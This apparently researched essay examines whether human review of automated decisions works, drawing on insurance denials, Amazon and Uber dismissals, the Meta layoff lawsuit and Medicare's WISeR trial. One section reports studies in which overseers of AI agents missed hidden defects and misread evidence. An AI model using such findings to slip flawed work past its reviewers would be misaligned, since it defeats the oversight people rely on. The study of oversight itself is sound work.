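If a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month, the four-minute review takes about four people and the fifteen-minute review about sixteen. Even with the slowest review, 100 wrong refusals still go out every month.

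Reviewing Cigna's 300,000 refusals at four minutes each would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100, or more than sixty doctors working full time for two months. Muney told ProPublica that checking each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Before PxDx, Cigna had often paid such bills because reviewing them cost more. Careful review would have wiped out much of the saving, and without quick signatures, Cigna might well have gone back to paying the claims.

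It's hard to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by their approval rates. A reviewer who catches 41% of the errors sends back 205 of the 10,000 cases, assuming she never rejects a correct one, and so approves about 98% of them, while a reviewer who never looks approves them all. An outsider who sees only these rates might easily think the second reviewer is just slightly more lenient. Measuring how well reviewers check requires knowing which cases are wrong, for example by planting errors, as Wiles and colleagues did.

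The careless reviewer is also right 95% of the time, because nineteen of every twenty refusals are correct. She may not overtrust the software. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of workers who weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against the standards by which their employer judges them. In the model, some workers rationally check less even without a psychological bias towards the machine, and small differences in how well people can check lead to large differences in what they do. If the model is right, telling reviewers to be more careful won't achieve much when a careful review takes an evening and nobody notices a careless one.

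### Checking the wrong thing

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have time and are trying to find them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Looks Fine to Me (2026)* describes a related failure among 36 people who oversaw AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The participants ran tests and inspected the agents' work, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than others. The sample is small, and testing an agent's work is not the same as judging a layoff, but the result is a good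 reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review worked.

In the firm that cut fifty jobs, the human resources director could have checked the support technician's ticket count against the records, found it correct, and might then have signed with a clear conscience. The useful check was to ask the department head what the technician had been doing all spring, but nothing on the list would have prompted the director to ask.

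The director would have had more influence before the system ran. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes *steering* an agent, which means setting its task, constraints and permissions in advance, from monitoring its work in progress and auditing it afterwards. It treats all three as necessary. A director who helped choose the criteria could have objected to counting tickets. If she sees only the finished list, she has to find the same flaw separately for each of the fifty names.

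### Being able to refuse

A reviewer who finds a mistake still has to be able to stop it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software narrows their options. In the study, 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe.

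In the first nine situations, the AI left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated their responsibility.

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. They had some reason to feel this way, because their only alternative was to reject the action, which could not save the drone. Across the four groups combined, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of cases. It is less clear whether the groups also differed in how much responsibility they assigned to the AI. The abstract reports no change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

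Many reviewers at work may have little more choice than the people with one option. Suppose a clerk can either approve a refusal to pay a patient's bill or leave it in a queue, where her supervisor will mark it overdue. She has the formal authority not to approve it, but withholding approval won't get the bill paid and will count against her. If she feels that the refusals are not really her doing, she is largely right, although her name is on the letters.

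The experiment also found that people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Faas and colleagues consider this promising because designers could remove dangerous options without making overseers feel less responsible. But they warn that designers might be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. An insurer, for example, could add a second "request more information" button that only delays the refusal by a week. Its clerks might then feel more responsible for refusals they still could not prevent.

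In the first nine situations, participants with only one option made better decisions than everyone else because the AI had already removed every wrong answer. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone should require human oversight where the human adds nothing to safety and has no meaningful choice. Refused claims and layoffs are harder than the drone task because no available AI is accurate enough to remove every wrong answer. The participants were also online volunteers, and no real drone was at risk, so the study is better evidence of how a lack of choice feels than of how professional reviewers behave.

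### When the software is called an employee

How an organisation describes its software may also affect how carefully people check its output. Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 human resources and finance managers, 813 of whom gave usable responses in the experiment with planted errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. Both employees supposedly reported to the manager. All three groups saw the same documents.

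The label made no significant difference across the whole sample, Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, but it did among the roughly 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. For these managers, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool reduced error detection by about 16%, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the version published in July 2026. Their requests for a further review rose by 44%, a figure also given in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*. They also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the accountability for the documents, and the AI about 8 points more.

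Emma Wiles, who led the research, told HRD that these managers were "kicking it down the road". One manager told the researchers about an AI agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, Krass reports, people at that organisation asked why Kevin had made a mistake, although an AI agent can't lose a bonus or explain itself to a tribunal.

The subgroup result warrants caution. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it had about 190 people, or around 60 for each of the three labels. Estimates from such small groups can vary a lot by chance, and researchers who examine several outcomes are more likely to find at least one striking difference. In the March draft, the shift in responsibility away from managers was statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%.

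The researchers assigned the labels at random, but not which organisations had AI agents on their charts. Those that did tended to be larger, and the managers from them were more junior, so something other than the chart might explain why the label mattered there. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' use of AI, and none of these produced the same pattern. This makes the chart a more plausible explanation, but only an experiment that randomly put AI agents on some organisations' charts could settle the question.

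Summaries of the study can make the finding look broader than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop in errors identified and the shift in accountability without mentioning that both come from a subgroup. In the March draft, the 16% is a fall in the *F1 score*, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct, so it isn't a simple count of missed errors.

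The increase in requests for a second review isn't necessarily bad. The researchers paid managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking if they had caught most. Because managers typically caught fewer than half, asking was often the right choice. A second review would help a recipient if the reviewer started afresh. But it adds very little checking beyond another signature if the second reviewer assumes that the first has read the file, while the first counts on the second to catch anything serious.

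### Requiring a human in the process

Many governments have responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. The American scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

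The 2026 studies mostly support Green's point about people's abilities. Managers missed more than half of the planted errors, and people overseeing agents ran checks that could not reveal the defect. These findings don't justify removing reviewers, because in the example of the 10,000 refusals, even a reviewer who catches only 41% of the errors spares 205 people a month a wrong refusal. Green objects to treating such a reviewer as sufficient protection.

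None of these experiments tested whether requiring a human to sign off makes organisations more willing to use bad systems, but the Cigna case is consistent with that idea. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers said it was acceptable. The doctors' signatures may have made the system easier to approve, though the published accounts don't give the lawyers' reasoning.

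Green proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public could then examine that evidence. Green was writing about government, but the same rule could apply to an insurer. Before relying on its doctors' signatures, the insurer would have to show how many wrong refusals they catch in the time it gives them.

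## Automated warnings, dismissals and layoffs

An employer accused of unfair dismissal may want to say that a person made the decision or that a machine did, depending on the complaint. Amazon has said both about the same warehouse. If a worker complains that a computer fired her, it helps the employer to have a manager's signature, as it helped Cigna to have doctors' signatures. If she says that her manager fired her out of spite, it helps more to say that software applied the same standard to everyone.

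### Time off task

Lecher (2019), in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for "productivity"*, drew on documents from a case before the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. A former worker at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore said the company had fired him for legally protected activity. Amazon's lawyer replied that the man had missed his productivity targets, and that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time staff, and Amazon had dismissed roughly 300 people there for low productivity in a little over a year. When the documents became public, Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and said that supervisors could override the system.

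The software tracked how fast each worker handled items and used their scanners to record *time off task*, the gaps between one scan and the next. In *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute of Their Shifts*, Gurley (2022) reported the limits at a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. A worker with 30 minutes of unexplained gaps in one day could get a written warning, and one who reached 30 minutes on three days within a year could lose their job. Those 90 minutes are less than 0.1% of a full-time working year.

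The software therefore selected people for discipline and prepared the notice. Managers still questioned workers about the gaps and could excuse them, but the warning would go ahead unless a manager stepped in.

A scanner can record that someone stopped working but not why. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, 2021) describes how Amazon fired Dayana Santos, a Staten Island worker with a good record, over her time off task on a single bad day that began with a late bus. Existing safeguards did not prevent the firing. Amazon announced only shortly before the article appeared that it would no longer dismiss people for one bad day, and that Santos and others like her could be rehired.

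In the Baltimore case, Amazon did have to answer to a public body, but the question was whether it had fired the man for a forbidden reason. Automation is a strong defence against that charge, because a system that counts scans has no personal motive for firing anyone. That defence doesn't show whether the target was reasonable, and the people who set the target were not the ones accused.

### What supervisors do with the system

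Supervisors disclaimed responsibility for discipline long before they could attribute it to software. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), a study of a gypsum plant, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner described the *screening function* of written rules. A foreman who punished a worker for being absent could say that it wasn't his idea and that he had to follow the rules like everyone else. This let him enforce discipline while staying on reasonable terms with the worker.

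Software can serve the same purpose, and its decisions may be harder to dispute. A worker can read a written rule and point out that it doesn't cover her case. But if neither she nor her supervisor knows how the software calculates her rate, "the system decided" may be all the supervisor can honestly tell her.

Monitoring data can also help supervisors win arguments with workers. Levy (2015), in *The Contexts of Control*, studied American truck drivers whose employers had installed electronic monitoring. Dispatchers had once depended on drivers' reports of traffic, weather and fatigue, but the monitoring data gave firms a basis for challenging those reports. Delfanti (2021), in *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism*, found a similar shift in power at an Amazon warehouse in Italy, and argued that the technology strengthened managers' authority over workers instead of replacing it.

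Supervisors also bend systems to protect people. Gouldner found that the plant's foremen often ignored minor rules, such as a ban on smoking, and got goodwill and cooperation in return. Wood's *Powerful Times* (2018) describes retail managers who altered unpredictable schedules to suit a worker's needs. At Amazon, the override is intended for cases such as a jammed machine that leaves a gap in someone's scans. A supervisor who invents the jam to save a good worker is bending the system.

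This protection helps whoever gets it, but it depends on the supervisor's goodwill. Wood calls the altered shifts "schedule gifts" and argues that they strengthen managers' power, because workers feel grateful for something they can't demand. A supervisor who can grant only a few favours will probably give them to people she likes. Quiet favours also hide problems from the people who set the targets. If supervisors excuse forty unfair warnings a month without saying why, head office may conclude that the target works well.

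There is less research on supervisors than on workers. Levy and Delfanti show how monitoring changes the balance of power, but they don't measure how often supervisors blame the system sincerely and how often they use it as an excuse. None of these studies establishes how many automated dismissals supervisors prevent, because a warning that a supervisor cancels rarely becomes a dispute.

### Drivers without a supervisor

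Some workers have no supervisor who could make exceptions to the system's decisions. Amazon Flex drivers deliver parcels in their own cars, and Amazon treats them as independent contractors. Soper (2021) reports in *Fired by Bot at Amazon* that software monitored whether drivers arrived on time, completed their routes and followed customers' delivery instructions. It then rated them from "Fantastic" down to "At Risk". A driver whose rating fell too low could lose the work by automated email.

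Software selected the drivers to dismiss, handled most of the approval and delivered the news. Drivers had ten days to appeal, and those who lost could pay $200 to go to arbitration (a private hearing in place of a court). Drivers told Soper that the replies to their appeals seemed automated, although Amazon said it investigated every appeal.

Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran in Phoenix, had delivered parcels for Amazon Flex for almost four years when the company ended his contract by email. He said the system had penalised him for problems he couldn't control, such as locked apartment complexes and a parcel locker that would not open. The software recorded only that the parcels had not arrived, while a supervisor who had driven the route might have known about the locked gates.

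Former Amazon managers told Soper that the company had expected the system to make mistakes, but had decided that trusting the algorithm was cheaper than paying people to investigate, as long as it could easily find new drivers. If so, senior people knowingly accepted some wrongful dismissals to save money, much as Cigna's officials had weighed angry customers against savings. Amazon called the drivers' complaints anecdotal and said they did not reflect the experience of most Flex drivers. Soper interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had dismissed them wrongly. Their accounts show how a mistake could happen, but there are too few of them to estimate how often it did.

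### The investigators in Kraków

Uber notified several drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud, and they lost their income from the app without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. They went to court in Amsterdam to find out what data Uber held on them and how it had reached its decision. Uber answered that software only flagged possible fraud, and that staff on its risk team in Kraków then investigated every case by hand.

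This made the human review central to the case, because European data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. The lower court had accepted Uber's account, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding, concluding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Turner, 2023).

The judges said that a company must make sure human oversight is meaningful, and that Uber had not shown this. According to WageIndicator's report of their reasoning, they had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber had warned a driver and temporarily blocked the account, and the risk team had then spoken to the driver before deciding whether to close it permanently. If the team had really been investigating, Uber should have been able to produce such examples. The court could check for careful review by asking for the evidence it would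 leave, without watching the reviewers work.

Uber then had to explain itself. The court ordered it to disclose the factors behind the dismissals and their general weighting, so that the drivers could challenge them. It also held that Uber could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold the information needed to explain a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, as reported in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. (ADCU is a drivers' union that supported the claim.)

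The dispute was about information, so the court did not have to decide whether any of the drivers had committed fraud. The ruling is good evidence that Uber could not demonstrate a real review, but it provides very little evidence about how accurate the fraud signals were.

In a linked case, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, also had to go to court to make the company answer their questions, and won their appeal. According to WageIndicator, they had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola distributed journeys among drivers. These scores can affect a driver's income without any dismissal. A driver who gets fewer good journeys may never know that a decision was made, and can't find a mistake in the score without access to it.

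In the collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak, 2026), a foundation alleges that Uber's software selects which drivers are offered each journey and sets their pay for it, with no human involvement. The claim concerns routine decisions that no supervisor would have time to make individually.

### Meta's 8,000 layoffs

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. It notified the employees in May, and 26 of them sued on 13 July. They allege that AI systems scored and ranked staff for the layoffs in a way that penalised people with disabilities and people who had taken medical or family leave. Meta denies this, and no court has found that AI selected anyone.

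*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes the inputs the plaintiffs allege, including a productivity score drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and messages. The plaintiffs also point to an internal assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own documents and communications, and dashboards that tracked how much each person used AI tools. They say these systems kept running while people were on leave.

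A score of this kind can fall during leave even if nobody intends it to. Suppose two engineers each complete ten tasks a week, and one takes twelve weeks of parental leave. Over a year she completes 400 tasks and her colleague 520, so her total is 23% lower. Over a six-month period that includes her whole leave, it is 46% lower. Dividing each total by the weeks worked would give both engineers the same score. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* describes a plaintiff who says her AI-adoption score fell in roughly this way, because the system counted her leave as a gap in her use of the tools instead of excluding it from the period measured.

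The two sides disagree about which steps the software took over. In their complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), the plaintiffs say Meta did not draw up the list through "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Meta says "workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI". Linh Doan, one of Meta's human resources directors, said in a sworn declaration that business leaders had chosen people by neutral criteria, including job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and specialised skills. Doan also said Meta had selected none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

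Even if business leaders made every choice themselves, they could have penalised leave by relying on performance ratings that already reflected it. The plaintiffs allege that the ratings depended partly on how much employees had adopted AI. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...* that Meta denies using AI usage to review performance or to choose people for dismissal. That denial, if true, rules out AI usage as a way for leave to have affected the dismissals. But if the plaintiffs are right, Meta's statement that people made the decisions could be true and still not answer their complaint.

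One allegation does not depend on software. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, report that a plaintiff with a serious health condition says his manager warned him that taking leave would get him selected for the layoffs. The manager might have known how a score worked, or might have been describing the views of the people who made the list. The allegation would be troubling either way, but it would support the claim about AI only if the manager knew how a score worked.

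The plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes through private arbitration, so they asked the court only to preserve their jobs in the meantime. Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July. He found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than showing they would probably win. But he held that arbitrators could later compensate them for most of what they could lose, including salary, health insurance and shares.

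He was more concerned about four plaintiffs with work visas sponsored by Meta, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. "Loss of immigration is different," he wrote, as quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four. The order did not cover the other 22 plaintiffs, who had equally good reason to want an explanation.

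The plaintiffs' main difficulty was evidence. Orrick observed that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", and said he had to take Meta at its word because they had nothing to rebut it with. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, rejected Uber's account of its review for lack of proof. The rulings differ partly because the plaintiffs in the Meta case wanted an emergency order, which has to be justified before the other side has handed over its records. Black (2026) notes in *Wave of the Future* that Orrick expected arbitration to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. But much also depends on who has to prove that a human review took place, because a worker who has to prove there was none will usually fail when the company holds all the records.

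At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said that the plaintiffs were also unlikely to get a longer-lasting injunction. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where they could pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoffs.

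Meta may therefore have to defend itself in 26 separate, confidential arbitrations. If an arbitrator found that a score had penalised employees for taking leave, other employees might never hear about it. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that even someone who proved that a system discriminated widely would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

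### How often are such decisions wrong?

These cases suggest a common error, in which software counts an interruption as poor performance because it has no information about the cause. Santos's bad day began with a late bus, and Normandin says he found locked gates. The Meta plaintiffs allege the same error with parental and medical leave. An experienced manager would often know the cause, but might still be unfair.

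These cases cannot show how common such errors are. People dispute decisions they think are wrong, and lawyers and journalists pick the clearest examples, so a collection of disputes will make almost any system look bad. But many mistaken decisions never reach a court or a newspaper. A Flex driver may not think the job is worth a $200 fee, and a laid-off engineer may find another job and prefer not to sue.

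These disputes do not show whether people would have done better, either. Human managers also misjudge workers and penalize them for taking leave. A fair comparison would need the same cases decided by both the software and managers who had not seen its scores, and a way to tell which decisions were right. None of the disputes produced a comparison like this.

The Meta case shows how little can be learned from the people who sue. All 26 plaintiffs had a connection to protected leave or a disability accommodation in the two years before the layoffs, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*. That connection is the basis of their claim, so people without one would not have joined the suit. If a tenth of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees had taken leave in that period, a layoff that ignored leave would still have removed about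 800 people who had taken it.

The useful comparison is between the layoff rate among people who took leave and the rate among everyone else. If 1,600 of the 8,000 had taken leave, their rate would be 20%, against about 9% for their colleagues. A gap that large would be strong evidence that something in the process had penalised leave, but it would not show whether the cause was an AI score or the managers' own ratings. Employers can make this comparison before they send any notices, and Holland & Hart advise them to do so.

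## Denied care and benefits, and why wrong denials stand

An experienced manager may know that a worker's numbers fell because she was on leave. Staff at a health insurer or a benefits agency rarely have that kind of knowledge, because they have never met the people they refuse. They decide from a file, and usually learn of a mistake only if someone appeals. A person who is ill or short of money may not manage to appeal, or may assume the refusal is right. The organisation then keeps the money, and its staff have little reason to think anything went wrong.

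### How many denials are wrong?

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests for treatment. Patients or their doctors appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 80. The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, is 80%, but the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong may be different.

If appeals always reach the right answer, 80 of the denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has looked again at the other 900. If those were all right, 8% of the 1,000 denials were wrong. If they were all wrong, the figure is 98%. In general:

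lowest possible share wrong = share appealed × overturn rate

highest possible share wrong = 1 − share appealed × (1 − overturn rate)

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below 80%. But some of the sickest patients also have strong cases and are the least able to appeal. Appeals alone don't show where in the range the true share falls.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. *Prior authorization* means getting the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2024, these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. If those appeals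 were decided correctly, between about 380,000 and 4 million denials were at least partly wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, also gives figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. The latest comparable appeals data are from 2022.

| Denials | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Possible share wrong |
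|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 80% | 8–98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9–98% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2–95% |

Even the low end of each range is uncertain. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing document, so the original denial may have been reasonable. Appeals can also uphold denials that were wrong.

Since 2026, a federal rule has required many insurers to publish their denial and overturn rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses the first results, for 2025. The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. But the rule does not require insurers to publish how many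 appeals they received, so nobody can use these figures to calculate how often denials may have been wrong. An insurer that reports reversing 0% may have had no appeals.

A high overturn rate might mean an appeals process works well. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely at appeals. In the individual marketplace, which has no automatic review, one large insurer reversed only 16% of the denials that were appealed. Its denials may have been unusually accurate, or it may have given the appeals little attention.

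Denial rates are also hard to compare. They ranged from 2% at one Medicaid insurer to 25% at one marketplace insurer, but these plans cover different people and require approval for different services. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Humana denied 5.8%. But Humana received more requests per member (2.2, compared with 1.0 at UnitedHealth), so each insurer issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

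### nH Predict and the date of the next review

In May 2022, Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall at home. A doctor later ordered intensive physical therapy. In July, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his stay in a skilled nursing facility, saying he could safely leave. Lokken and his family appealed several times and lost. They paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died a year later.

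His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for patients recovering after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that the program predicts how much care a patient should need by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and that this prediction determines when UnitedHealthcare will stop paying (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*).

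UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a planning aid. According to the company's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the program estimates how much function a patient will regain, how long they will stay in the facility and what help they will need afterwards. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimates to help set the next review date. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director. Only a medical director, who is a doctor, can deny coverage, and the company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

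Even if this account is accurate, the program could still affect who loses coverage. Suppose it predicts a stay of 17 days for a patient who is healing slowly. If the coordinator schedules the review for day 17 instead of day 25, the patient faces a possible denial eight days earlier. The doctor who denies coverage may never have seen the prediction that led to the review. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, so the program's effect depends largely on how free they feel to depart from the prediction.

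The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appeals that patients won. It also alleges that UnitedHealthcare kept using the program because the company knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If that means 2 in every 1,000 denials, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.2% to over 99.9%, depending on how many of the other 998 were wrong. The appeals are therefore almost no evidence of a 90% error rate. The alleged motive doesn't depend on that rate, because if almost nobody appeals, a company saves money on wrong denials whether they are common or rare.

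A patient who wins an appeal may be denied again. Dale Tetzloff, who was 74 and had suffered a stroke, lost his coverage after 20 days in a nursing facility. His wife appealed and won, but UnitedHealthcare ended his coverage again after 40 days, and the family would have had to appeal again.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna lawsuit, a court can examine how the insurer reached its decisions without ruling on whether each patient needed the care.

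The plaintiffs then asked for internal records, and UnitedHealth objected that many were irrelevant. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota largely sided with the plaintiffs in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how much money the company expected to save, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

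The order also covers records, going back to November 2017, of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors. The plaintiffs sought these records as evidence of incentives to use nH Predict. The records may be more revealing than the code because they could show what happened to a coordinator who ignored a prediction, not just how the program reached it. The claim that managers pressed staff to follow the program remains an allegation until the records become public.

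The court cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the software nH Predict in 2019. The insurer introduced the two together, so the rate might have risen because of the software's predictions, because naviHealth's staff applied the criteria more strictly, or both.

In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken lost his coverage.

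### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare has generally paid for treatment without asking doctors to get permission first. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Doctors there now need advance approval for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain, if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI.

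CMS had reason to worry about waste. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, a treatment for wounds that do not heal, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. CMS pays the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims the cost of their reviews. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that the WISeR companies instead receive a percentage of the savings, calculated from "requests that did not result in a paid claim".

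CMS included some safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also lowers the payments of companies that score badly on speed and accuracy, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says documents it obtained show that the reduction is only 5–10%.

Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands. It denies 1,000 requests, doctors appeal 100 and win 80, and its earnings fall from $100,000 to $92,000. A 10% penalty for poor quality would bring them down to about $83,000. If all 1,000 denials had been wrong, the company would still keep more than four fifths of the money. (It would earn less if doctors resubmitted some requests and got approval that way.)

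EFF sued CMS in March for records about the trial. In September, Cohen (2026) published about 1,000 pages of them in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. The records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more requests than it approved. The companies were supposed to respond within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days.

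In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released over 800 more pages in October, including warnings that CMS had sent to four of the companies. In these letters, which Hanson describes, CMS told Genzeon, which covers New Jersey, in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. It told Zyter in Arizona that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters. In March, it told Virtix about complaints of blank or incomplete letters and of "denial patterns that raise questions". A patient who receives no letter, or one without reasons, may not know what to appeal. Withholding payment after a successful appeal is then a weak safeguard, because there may be no appeal.

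Doctors also suspected the AI of making mistakes. An Arizona doctor told Tahir that a patient who needed a neck injection received a denial about the mid-back. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. The chief executive of Humata Health, the company reviewing requests in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. It is unclear whether software or a person made these errors, but a clinician who had read the files carefully should have caught both.

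Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington state, applied for a spinal injection for severe back pain. Virtix's reviewers denied it on 4 March, his provider appealed, and he got approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he applied. *Snapshot Report*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, describes his case and a survey of 16 hospitals, which reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. Cantwell opposes the trial, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, so both had reasons to emphasise the harm. But CMS's own records confirm that there were long delays, though they don't show how many patients lost care they needed.

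Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the trial, told Tahir that the trial "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care", and that the agency was resolving the payment backlogs in Arizona. A CMS spokesperson said that clinicians oversee all AI decisions and that poor performance will lead to corrective action, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews.

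These exchanges hold the companies accountable to some degree, because CMS can question them, demand changes and withhold money. But the public learned of the letters only after a lawsuit. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first. The Senate voted 50–46 in July against taking up a repeal, and the trial is due to run until the end of 2031.

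### Robodebt

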